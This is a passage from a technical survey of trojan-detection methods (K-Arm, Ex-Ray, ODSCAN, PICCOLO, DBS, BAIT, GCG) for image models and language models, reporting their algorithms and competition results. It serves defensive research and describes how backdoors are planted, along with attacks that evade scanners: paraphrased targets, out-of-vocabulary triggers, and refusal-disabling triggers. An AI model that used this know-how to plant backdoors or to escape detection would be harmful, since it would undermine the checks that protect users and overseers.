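| With pre-screening | 0.76 | 141 | 0.80 | 166 | 0.79 | 111 |
| With pre-screening and the two-way check | 0.89 | 341 | 0.91 | 291 | 0.89 | 204 |

Pre-screening made K-Arm about ten times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. The two-way check then roughly doubled the running time but raised the AUC by 0.10 to 0.13, so natural trojans must have caused a large share of the errors.

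Ex-Ray, from the same group, addresses the same problem by checking whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. For example, if two people in a face classifier differ only in their noses, a patch that looks like the second person's nose is a natural trigger.

Let g(x) be the list of features that an image x produces at a late layer, and h the rest of the network. For a source class V and a target class T, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask M over the features, with values between 0 and 1, such that

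h((1 − M)·g(x_V) + M·g(x_T)) = T

h(M·g(x_V) + (1 − M)·g(x_T)) = V

Swapping the selected features between an image of V and an image of T must swap their labels. Both directions matter because a patch can also work by weakening V's features without adding any of T's.

Ex-Ray computes this mask twice. M₁ comes from comparing clean images of V with clean images of T, and M₂ from comparing images of V with the same images after adding the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

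Σ min(M₁, M₂) > c × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

where c is a threshold between 0 and 1. Take five features and M₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with M₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8) has an overlap of 1.8 and a smaller mask total of 1.8, a ratio of 1, so it is natural. A trigger with M₂ = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0.2) has an overlap of 0.2 and a smaller total of 2, a ratio of 0.1, so it probably comes from an attacker. Because few clean images are available and the optimisation is noisy, Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job, meaning that it swaps the labels of at least 80% of the images in the other comparison.

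Liu and colleagues applied Ex-Ray to the triggers that ABS found in the training models.

| Round and trigger type | Trojans found by ABS | Trojans left after Ex-Ray | False alarms by ABS | False alarms left after Ex-Ray | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
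| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

False alarms fell by 78% to 91% in these rounds, but Ex-Ray also dismissed 15% to 30% of the trojans that ABS had found. The accuracies slightly overstate the method's performance because clean models outnumber trojaned ones in every row. In the round 4 polygon comparison, calling every model clean would have given an accuracy of 0.78.

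Ex-Ray's mistakes are understandable. In one trojaned model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the signs in one class happened to have red borders while those in the other had white ones. The trigger therefore shared many features with the natural difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray dismissed it. In one clean model, the two classes were so similar that small arbitrary changes could make the model confuse them. Those changes resembled neither class, so Ex-Ray did not dismiss the false alarm.

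### Scores in the image rounds of 2020 and 2021

On the hidden test models, which included both polygon and filter triggers, Purdue's two entries had similar results.

| Entry | Round 1 AUC | Round 2 AUC | Round 3 AUC | Round 4 AUC | Cross-entropy, in order of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.29, 0.33 |
| ABS with Ex-Ray | – | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 |

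K-Arm ranked first in rounds 1 and 3 and second in rounds 2 and 4 when the team wrote its paper. ABS with Ex-Ray ranked first in rounds 2 and 4. Cross-entropy differences of only 0.01 to 0.03 decided the order.

Ex-Ray improved on ABS, but how much it added is harder to say because two papers report very different leaderboard AUCs for ABS alone. Liu and colleagues report 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 in rounds 2, 3 and 4, while Shen and colleagues report 0.53, 0.56 and 0.48. The two papers share several authors, so ABS's performance evidently depends heavily on its settings.

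Liu and colleagues tuned the maximum trigger size and other settings on each round's labelled models, so their steady scores over four rounds show only that the method transfers with retuning. K-Arm used the same size threshold of 300 for all TrojAI models, which is closer to an unchanged detector. Universal Litmus Patterns, which uses learned queries, did much worse. Shen and colleagues trained it on 500 models from round 1, and it reached an AUC of only 0.59 on the hidden models of the same round. They suspect that it overfitted, and note that the classes differed from one TrojAI model to the next, unlike in the experiments it was designed for.

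SRI, the other main team to use trigger inversion in these rounds, reconstructed triggers and then fed measurements from that process to a classifier trained on labelled models. (SRI's later TopoTrigger, which belongs with the combined methods, developed this further.) Liu and colleagues retrained an SRI detector on 800 round 2 models and tested it on 304 others, without filter triggers. It caught 120 of 146 trojaned models and raised 17 false alarms on 158 clean ones, an accuracy of 0.86. When they replaced the trained classifier with a simple cut-off, the accuracy on round 2 models was only 0.54, so the reconstructed triggers contained useful information beyond their size. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of SRI's full detector only to 0.88, presumably because the classifier had already learned to recognise many natural triggers.

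### The search explosion in object detection

An object detector returns many boxes for each picture, each with a label and a confidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) extended trigger inversion to such models in *ODSCAN*. They explain that a scanner for object detectors has to work out which boxes an attack affects. The Purdue team entered their scanner in TrojAI's rounds 10 and 13.

An object detector with 80 classes has 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs of source and target classes, and a scanner has to search each pair separately. For each pair, it must also choose which object to place the trigger near and which boxes' labels should change. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have taken about 50 hours per model on average in round 10. That is about 300 times the 10-minute limit.

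ODSCAN brings this down to a few hundred seconds per model.

1. Run the model on a few clean images and select the few class pairs most likely to be involved in an attack.
2. Place a candidate trigger near an object of the source class. For a few steps, optimise it to give all the boxes the target label.
3. Keep the boxes whose confidence in the target label stands out, and continue optimising for those. Repeat the selection as the trigger improves.
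4. Restrict the mask to the shape of a polygon throughout the search.
5. Test the finished trigger by its attack success rate (ASR) and by how confident the affected boxes are.

Step 3 matters because the boxes do not all respond to the trigger. *Django* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2023) notes that existing inversion methods assume a trigger affects every example equally, which fails in object detection. Suppose a candidate trigger gives three boxes a probability of 0.9 for the target label, and seven others can't get above 0.001. The cross-entropy loss is 0.1 for each of the three boxes and 6.9 for each of the seven. Over 99% of the total loss then comes from boxes that will never change, and gradient descent will optimize mainly for those boxes. With them dropped, the loss measures how well the trigger works on the boxes it can affect.

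The polygon restriction helps with models trained to ignore inexact triggers. On these, an unrestricted search may end up with scattered pixels that don't activate the trojan. But the search still has to be able to change the shape of the polygon gradually. For a convex polygon, one can do this by writing the mask at pixel p as a product with one factor per side:

m(p) = Πₖ 1/(1 + e^(−s(aₖ·p + bₖ)))

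Each factor is close to 1 on the inner side of a straight line and close to 0 on the outer side, and s sets how sharp the edge is. A four-sided mask needs 12 numbers for its sides, while a mask that sets each pixel separately over a 50 × 50 area needs 2,500. The program can use gradients to move the sides instead of trying shapes one by one. Excluding whole-image triggers is reasonable for object detectors, because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily put a filter over a street.

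Step 5 is necessary because optimised patches can reach an ASR above 50% even on clean object detectors, while reconstructions of planted triggers often reach only 50% to 70%. ASR alone therefore separates clean from trojaned detectors poorly, so ODSCAN also checks the confidence of the boxes.

On 594 models from the two rounds, ODSCAN's accuracy averaged 94%, compared with 61% for scanners that the Purdue team had adapted from image classification. It came second on the round 10 leaderboard with an AUC of 0.951, behind a customised version of itself from the same group. It won round 13 with an AUC of 0.926, and the team reports a 21.4% lead over the next entry.

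The Purdue team attributes the difference in results to how the rounds were designed. Round 10 used two model architectures and a single dataset, which favoured meta-classifiers because the labelled models closely resembled the hidden ones. Round 13 used various datasets and architectures. Linear weight classification fell from 0.96 to 0.52 between the rounds, which fits this explanation. ODSCAN fell by only 0.025, as expected of a method that examines each model separately. But several things changed at once, including the triggers, so the comparison can't show how much of the meta-classifiers' fall was due to the variety of datasets and how much to the variety of architectures.

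### Naming the target label and locating the patch

Two tracks of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge directly measured how well entrants reconstructed trojans. Mazeika and colleagues report the following results, with Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD as baselines.

| Entry | Target label, accuracy (%) | Trigger synthesis, IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6 | 28.4 |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2 | 28.1 |
| Exness | 95.5 | 11.1 |
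| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 55.7 | 6.6 |
| ABS (baseline) | 41.6 | – |
| MNTD (baseline) | 28.6 | 5.5 |

PurdueRutgers combined parts of K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, another trigger inversion method. HRI and Exness used trigger inversion for part of their work. Most winning teams mixed methods, so their scores may not reflect inversion alone.

HRI predicted the wrong target for only 14 of the 1,000 test networks, compared with 443 for Neural Cleanse. Locating the trigger was far harder. IoU, the shared area divided by the total area covered, falls quickly when a prediction is slightly off. If the true patch is 5 × 5 pixels and the predicted patch is the same size but two pixels too far right and one too low, they share 3 × 4 = 12 pixels and cover 25 + 25 − 12 = 38, for an IoU of 32%. An average IoU of 28% can therefore come from predictions that are roughly in the right place, and Mazeika and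 colleagues say that the winning predictions overlapped the true patch most of the time.

Searching for the smallest mask also suits this metric poorly. In one of Wang and colleagues' face classifiers, the trigger covered 576 pixels and the reconstructed mask had a size of 171. Even if the whole mask lay inside the trigger, the IoU would be only about 30%. Yet a small or misplaced pattern can still identify the target label, because the detector only has to find the label that is easiest to reach. This may explain why the same teams did so well in one track and so modestly in the other.

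The organisers also made the search harder by training the networks not to respond to inexact triggers, so a partly correct guess produced little response for gradient descent to follow. Because of this training, a low IoU could not be explained by a network having learned a second trigger that nobody planted.

### Triggers that are not small or consistent

Neural Cleanse relies on the planted trigger being much smaller than any pattern that would cause the same misclassification without a trojan. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on traffic signs beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the mask reconstructed for the attacked label was no longer an outlier. On the face classifier with 1,283 labels, they could still detect triggers covering 39% of the image, because getting every face classified as an unattacked label took a much larger change.

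Size is also a crude measure of how visible a trigger is. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points to triggers that look like natural reflections, as in a photograph taken through a window. They barely change how the picture looks but affect so many pixels that the mask exceeds the threshold. Neural Cleanse may then reconstruct the trigger correctly and still report the network as clean. It can also make the opposite error, because the search can find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned.

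Planting many trojans at once also defeats the outlier test. Suppose five of the ten labels in the earlier example had masks between 12 and 20, while the other five kept sizes between 66 and 75. The median would fall to 43, the MAD would rise to about 27, and no label would have an index above 1. In practice the test failed at a smaller share of trojaned labels. On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels, it became unreliable once more than eight had their own trigger, although the search still reconstructed all the triggers.

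ABS searches for filter triggers separately, optimising a small image transformation instead of a mask. In round 3, Ex-Ray wrongly dismissed a larger share of the filter trojans that ABS had found than of the polygon trojans. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods which look for a static pixel pattern will miss style changes, and they add constraints on the network's internal features to the search. Triggers made of ordinary objects are also difficult. When Liu and colleagues raised the size limit far enough to find triggers that combined two objects, ABS flagged all 20 clean networks along with the five trojaned ones. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to four and kept all five detections, but the test was very small.

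A trigger may also vary from image to image, so that no single pattern is exceptionally small. K-Arm's pre-screening can still help because it uses the scores for clean images. In tests by Shen and colleagues, it identified all eight networks with such triggers and flagged none of the clean networks. Shen and colleagues also built an attack against the pre-screening that penalises high scores for the target label on clean images. The attack reduced K-Arm's detection rate on ten networks from 100% to 70%, but it also reduced the networks' accuracy on clean images from 80.0% to 71.4%, which a buyer might well notice. GRASP, an attack that Reese and colleagues describe, changes how the network responds to inputs close to those that carry the trigger. Gradient descent then no longer leads to the trigger, but the attack remains effective.

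A trigger can make an object detector report a "ghost" object where there is none or miss a real one, and a search for changed labels would not find either effect. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* describes current defences as fundamentally inadequate against such attacks. ODSCAN's published code runs one search for changed labels and another for ghost objects, which covers some of the possible effects.

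## Reconstructing triggers and target texts in language models

Trigger inversion in images changes pixel colours gradually and checks whether the target label becomes more likely. This doesn't work for text, because no word lies halfway between "way" and "table". To search for triggers in text, the TrojAI teams first needed a continuous representation of words. With later generative models, the target was unknown as well as the trigger, because these models have no short list of labels to try.

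### Why gradients stop at words

A language model splits a text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary. In BERT, the word "way" is token 2126. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Every later step is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to an embedding would affect the output. The lookup has no gradient, because there is no token between 2126 and 2127, and token 2127 is an unrelated word.

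Optimising an embedding directly and then picking the nearest real word can fail to recover a trigger. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives an example from TrojAI's round 6, a sentiment classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 sample sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter. BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, and training doesn't determine how the model responds between them, so most embeddings that cause a misclassification don't correspond to any word.

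Searching over mixtures of tokens can also fail to recover a trigger word that spans several tokens. The trigger "immensity" consists of three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, an existing method that PICCOLO adapted as a baseline, optimised the three positions independently and found "im", "van" and "duty". These tokens changed the label of at most 70% of the sentences, while the real trigger changed all of them.

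### PICCOLO

PICCOLO, from the Purdue team, searches for whole words. It represents an unknown word as a list x of about 7,000 probabilities, one for each word in a list of common English words. Two matrix multiplications turn x into embeddings:

e = x · M₁ · M₂

M₁ contains the tokens of each word, and M₂ contains the embedding of each token. For a known word, x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying gives the same embeddings as the lookup. For an unknown word, x can change gradually. Raising the probability of "immensity" raises the probabilities of "im", "men" and "sity" together, in the correct positions, so the search can't mix parts of different words. When the team searched for separate tokens instead, accuracy on the round 6 test models fell from 0.907 to 0.819.

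The program inserts two unknown words into clean sentences and optimises them for each possible target label in turn. It keeps each candidate word's probability between 0 and 1 but makes the probabilities add up to 1 only once every 30 steps. Liu and colleagues found that making them add up to 1 at every step kept the real trigger words from reaching high probabilities.

Long triggers need more than a search over single words and pairs. In another round 6 model, the trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it activated the trojan reliably. "Discern belief commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th among PICCOLO's candidates, and the top 330 words form nearly six million combinations of three, even ignoring order.

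PICCOLO avoids this search by testing whether the model is unusually sensitive to a likely trigger word.

1. Insert the word into half of a set of ordinary sentences. Train a linear classifier to detect the word from the model's internal summary of each sentence, which is also a list of numbers. The classifier's weights θ show how the model encodes the word's presence.
2. Vary each number in the summary over its normal range, and measure how much the gap between the target label's score and the original label's score changes. This is the number's importance, I.
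3. Compute d = Σ θᵢIᵢ, and report a trojan if d exceeds 170.

Suppose a summary has three numbers and a word mainly affects the first, with θ = (3, 0, 0.5). If the model's decision also depends mainly on the first number, with I = (4, 1, 0), then d = 12. If it depends mainly on the second, with I = (0, 5, 1), then d = 0.5. In the round 6 model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while the most likely trigger word in a clean model scored at most 119.

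The test is rough because importance is never negative and doesn't show whether the word moves the score towards or away from the target label. Still, without the test, accuracy on the round 6 test models fell from 0.907 to 0.769.

Liu and colleagues report these leaderboard results for the hidden test models.

| Round | Task | PICCOLO, AUC | PICCOLO, CE | Best rival, AUC | Best rival, CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
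| 5 | Sentiment classification | 0.936 | 0.325 | 0.958 | 0.252 |
| 6 | Sentiment classification | 0.943 | 0.255 | 0.919 | 0.362 |
| 7 | Entity recognition | 0.920 | 0.297 | 0.908 | 0.330 |

PICCOLO ranked first in rounds 6 and 7, and in round 6 it was the only entry with a cross-entropy below the programme's threshold of 0.3465. Round 5 favoured trained classifiers because many of the same triggers appeared in the training, test and holdout models, so a classifier could learn the triggers themselves. PICCOLO's own round 5 entry included a trained classifier too, so its score in that round doesn't measure trigger inversion alone. Round 6 also supplied far fewer labelled models than round 5, which must have made it harder for entrants who relied on training.

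Across 3,839 models, about half trojaned, PICCOLO had an AUC of around 0.9. GBDA reached 0.70, and T-miner, which trains a text generator to find triggers, reached 0.53. Some of the models were trojaned with attacks that have no fixed trigger phrase. Hidden Killer rewrites sentences into a certain structure, such as one with an opening "when you" clause, and Combination Lock replaces words with synonyms. PICCOLO classified at least 90% of these models correctly because the rewriting makes certain words much more common in the poisoned data, and the models learn to react to those words.

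An attacker can exploit PICCOLO's limited vocabulary by choosing trigger words outside its list. In the team's tests, PICCOLO detected only 53% to 58% of the models trojaned this way. Larger lists of 14,000 and 21,000 words raised this to 83% to 87% when they covered the trigger words, but needed more graphics memory.

### DBS and the temperature

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, keep the mixture of tokens but gradually force it towards a single real token. In their method, DBS, each position in the trigger holds a weighted average of all token embeddings. The weight of token j is

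αⱼ = e^(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ e^(wₖ/λ)

where the search adjusts the numbers w, and λ is called the temperature. For three tokens with w = 2, 1 and 0, the weights are as follows.

| Temperature λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With the same w, the mixture is far from any real token at a temperature of 2 but almost exactly token 1 at 0.25.

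Neither a high nor a low temperature works throughout the search. At a high temperature, the loss changes smoothly, but the search easily finds mixtures that cause misclassification, even in clean models, but don't correspond to any word. At a low temperature, the search finds real tokens but tends to get stuck on ones that don't activate the trojan.

DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set limit, it halves the temperature. Otherwise it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to w. For example, if the loss is high after the temperature has fallen from 2 to 0.25, DBS raises the temperature to 1.25 and continues the search from a different point. DBS records a trigger only when every position has settled on one token and the loss is still low.

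Backtracking works because the program can tell when it has found only a local solution rather than the best one, which it can't do in most optimisation problems. The attacker has trained the model to respond to the trigger, so the correct solution must have a very small loss at any temperature, and a real token with a large loss must be wrong.

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 models, all the training and test models from rounds 6 to 8. They used a quarter of the training models to set the detection threshold for each task. The table shows results on the test models, with the best of four baselines in the last column.

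| Round | Task | DBS, accuracy | Seconds per model | Best baseline, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sentiment classification | 0.954 | 202 | 0.854 |
| 7 | Entity recognition | 0.916 | 599 | 0.897 |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.905 | 532 | 0.783 |

PICCOLO's accuracy on the same test models was 0.91 in round 6 and 0.90 in round 7. DBS did slightly better in both rounds, although it has no test for partial triggers.

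An attacker can make the search harder by training the model to ignore parts of the trigger, as the organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge did with images. DBS had an accuracy of 0.875 against such an attack, compared with 0.95 against Hidden Killer and 1.00 against Combination Lock. Shen and colleagues also tried to keep the loss on trigger inputs from becoming very small during training. A strong version of this attack reduced DBS's accuracy to between 0.55 and 0.65, but the trigger then worked only about half the time.

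*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, 2025) also reports recovering the actual trigger phrases. Its method compares a candidate phrase with a few clean examples from the suspected target class, and flags a trojan if the phrase causes many misclassifications with unusually high confidence.

A trigger can also be split between an image and a text. Models that answer questions about images are vulnerable to this attack. Neither part activates the trojan alone, so a search that varies only the question gets no signal to guide it. SRI's TIJO optimises both parts together. It adds the visual part to the features of the objects in the image rather than to the pixels, because these models typically extract the features in a separate step. Reese and colleagues report that TIJO raised the AUC for detecting such trojans from 0.6 to 0.92.

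### Generative models have no list of labels

PICCOLO and DBS try every label as a possible target. This is easy for a sentiment classifier with two labels, but the target of a generative model can be any text. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of seven tokens. Running a trigger search for each is infeasible. The problem is much easier when the target is known, as it was in the 2023 NeurIPS challenge.

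In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to reconstruct the trigger and target together. Their program adjusted a candidate trigger until the model responded the same way to different prompts. It then took the most likely first token as the start of the target and moved on to the second. At each stage, the trigger also had to keep producing the tokens already found. In their example, four different optimisers ended with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

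### How BAIT finds a fixed target

The Purdue team then stopped looking for the trigger. BAIT reconstructs only the target text, using prompts that don't contain the trigger. This works because of how language models learn. For a prompt x and a reply y₁, y₂, …, training minimises

−Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so the model learns to predict each token of the reply from both the prompt and the earlier tokens. At the first token, only the trigger can indicate that the fixed target should follow. From then on, the target's own words do so as well.

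In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 examples, 100 contain the trigger and have the reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." If 50 clean replies also start with "We have", then 100 of the 150 replies with this opening continue with "kidnapped". After "We have kidnapped", all 100 continue with "you". No clean example contains this phrase, so training never penalises the model for continuing the target text when the trigger is absent.

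Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's token t, given its earlier tokens and an arbitrary prompt. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)]

where ε is the share of poisoned examples, m the length of the target and V the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the correct full reply is α for poisoned training examples and β for clean ones. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound never falls below 0.78. The large vocabulary makes the second term of the denominator negligible, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m).

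The proof doesn't fully cover BAIT. In the proof, the trigger is present with probability ε, but BAIT's prompts never contain it. A model could in principle check for the trigger before every token of the target. The team's measurements are better evidence. When they gave four trojaned models the beginning of the target, the next token's average probability stayed high on all of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, found that trojaned models produce the target with abnormally high and consistent confidence, a similar effect that they call "sequence lock".

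BAIT needs about 20 benign prompts and the model's token probabilities, but no access to the weights.

1. Choose a token from the vocabulary and place it after every prompt as the start of the reply.
2. Average the next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token dominates. If H is 1 or more, abandon this start. If it is 0.5 or less, add the most likely token to the reply.
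4. If H lies in between, try each of the five most likely tokens and look one step ahead. Keep the one that leads to the most certain next token.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the reply ends or has 20 tokens. Its Q-score is the average of the probabilities of the chosen tokens.
6. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary. Report a trojan if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

The averaging in step 2 separates a planted target from an ordinary sentence. Suppose a trojaned model has the target "Buy Zorax today", where Zorax is an invented product. BAIT gives the model three prompts, about national parks, a simple meal and the news, and starts each reply with "Buy". The table compares the trojaned model with a clean one, without applying the entropy limit.

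| Model and next token | Parks | Meal | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, "Zorax" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Trojaned, "today" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trojaned, end of reply | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Clean, "fresh" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Clean, "ingredients" | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Clean, "and" | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The trojaned model's Q-score is 0.97, and the clean model's is 0.36. The clean model gives "fresh" a fairly high probability after the question about a meal, but not after the other prompts. A text can get a high average only if it is nearly certain whatever the prompt.

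The look-ahead in step 4 matters because 20 prompts give imprecise averages. In a model with the kidnapping target, the tokens after "We" included "are" at 0.26 and "have" at only 0.17. Always choosing the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and BAIT would have missed the trojan. One step further on, the best token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the target. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. (The entropy limits presumably use base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms, a distribution whose highest probability is 0.26 has an entropy of at least 1.35, so BAIT would have abandoned this start.)

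On two sets of ten models, always taking the most likely token gave AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.0 but took over 3,000 seconds per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead kept both at 1.0 and cut the time to between 500 and 700 seconds.

### BAIT's results

Reese and colleagues tested BAIT on 125 language models, 122 open models and three from OpenAI. On the open models, BAIT's AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods the team had adapted to search for the trigger and target together. The best of these, an adapted DBS, reached 0.64. This joint search was hard for methods designed for a known target, so the gap mainly shows the benefit of not having to find the trigger. BAIT's precision and recall at the 0.9 threshold imply two mistakes on the 122 models, one missed trojan and one false alarm.

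The team also tested BAIT on three OpenAI models without access to their weights. They planted the trojans through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets word for word. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which was close enough to raise suspicion but misleading about the attacker's aim.

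Shen and colleagues also scanned 20 larger models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and classified all of them correctly. Running time depends heavily on vocabulary size because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. In one set of tests, scans averaged 290 seconds for LLaMA2-7B and 2,395 seconds for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's round llm-pretrain-apr2024. The organisers then released a revised version of the round, and BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt "without any tuning", according to Reese and colleagues. Its entry was the first from any team for the revision, and the next came weeks later. This is a clear case of an unchanged detector transferring to new models, and it's more convincing than a perfect score reached after many submissions.

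However, the round had only 12 test models. If half were trojaned, a random ranking would be perfect only once in 924 tries, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But a detector that misses one trojaned model in five would still catch all six 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how often BAIT would fail on a large set of models. It is also weak evidence of how well BAIT handles other kinds of target, because the TrojAI models that the team describes all had random fixed sentences as triggers and targets.

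### Looking for memorised text

SRI's memorisation score also had an AUC of 1.00 on llm-pretrain-apr2024. It rests on the idea that a trojaned model has memorised a rare combination of trigger and reply. Reese and colleagues define the score of a beginning x and a continuation y as

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

The fraction equals P(y | x) / P(y), which measures how much more likely the continuation becomes after that beginning. If a sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹² in general and 0.9 after a certain phrase, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 27.5. For an ordinary continuation that becomes a hundred times more likely after its beginning, the logarithm is 4.6. The factor P(x, y) gives more weight to sequences that the model is likely to generate.

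The program has the model generate text, tries different places to split each sequence into x and y, and keeps the split with the highest score. It estimates P(y) by sampling, because summing over every possible x is infeasible. It flags the model as trojaned if the highest score is suspiciously high. On the TrojAI round, it ranked every trojaned model above every clean one, but its cross-entropy was 0.28, about what a detector would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 0.76.

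Unlike BAIT, this method can recover the trigger along with the target. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) extends the idea and finds that text extracted from a model can often include whole poisoning examples, with the trigger, prompt and target output. Its scanner then searches this text instead of the full vocabulary, identifying the trigger by changes inside the model that occur when it is present. This makes the search much smaller, but it depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples well enough to repeat them.

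### When the target text varies

BAIT and the memorisation score both work best when the attacker has trained the model to produce one fixed text. BAIT relies on each word of the target predicting the next, and the memorisation score relies on an unusually strong link between a particular beginning and its continuation. Both signals weaken if the trojan produces a different text each time.

Shen and colleagues tested this by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!" instead of the sentence itself.

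| Poisoned examples | Paraphrases | Attack success | Highest Q-score | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | No |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | No |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | Yes |

BAIT missed the weaker attacks but caught the reliable ones, which suggests that a well-trained trojan can be detected even when the wording of its output varies a little. But the test used only four models, and all the paraphrases praised the same man in a few words. It didn't cover targets that share a purpose but no wording.

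The team also scattered words from the target through clean replies, so that the model would learn to continue them in other ways. When poisoned examples and these altered clean replies each made up 20% of the training data, the Q-score fell to 0.8925, just below the threshold, and the trigger still worked 91% of the time. However, the model's score on ordinary prompts dropped by a third. The clean models for which the team lists Q-scores all scored below 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would have caught this model and others with even more altered training data, though it might also have produced more false alarms on other clean models.

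Target texts are harder to reconstruct in code models because ordinary programs contain many sequences that are nearly certain once they begin. After "import numpy as", almost any code model will predict "np". The developers of a rival scanner tested BAIT on code-generating models that attackers had trained to write insecure programs. BAIT often mistook harmless code structures for targets, and these false alarms resemble the natural trojans of image classifiers. BAIT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was close to zero on several models. Even when the developers gave it the first token of the target, it recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

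Some trojans have no target text. A trigger that switches off a model's refusals, for example, produces instructions for whatever the user has asked about, so the reply depends on the request. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that BAIT's search for a target sequence doesn't apply to such attacks. The search therefore can't be used on the kind of backdoor planted in the 2024 SaTML competition. Replies from TrojAI's later advertising trojans have no fixed opening, but the advertisement may still contain a product name or phrase that a scanner could recover.

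## Searching for triggers when the planted behaviour is known

Entrants in the 2023 NeurIPS challenge and the 2024 SaTML competition knew what the trojans did and had to find inputs that set them off, whereas BAIT and the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* are not given the target. Knowing the behaviour makes the search easier because a program can check whether each change to a candidate string brings the model closer to the target. But this check will also accept strings that produce the behaviour but were never planted as triggers.

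In the 2023 challenge, each of the 100 targets was an exact text, such as a harmful shell command. The trojaned models were versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, and had 1.4 billion parameters in the base track and 6.9 billion in the large track. Entrants also had the original models without trojans. In the SaTML competition, one trigger had to work on every request, and the harmful answers had no fixed wording.

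### The GCG loop

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes how the Confirm Labs team came first in the base track and second in the large track using greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). Other leading teams used similar methods. Researchers had published GCG earlier in 2023 as a way to make aligned chat models comply with harmful requests, so it doesn't need a trojan to work.

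PICCOLO and DBS optimise mixtures of words or tokens and push them towards real ones. GCG keeps a string of real tokens throughout and replaces one token at a time. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes GCG's loop.

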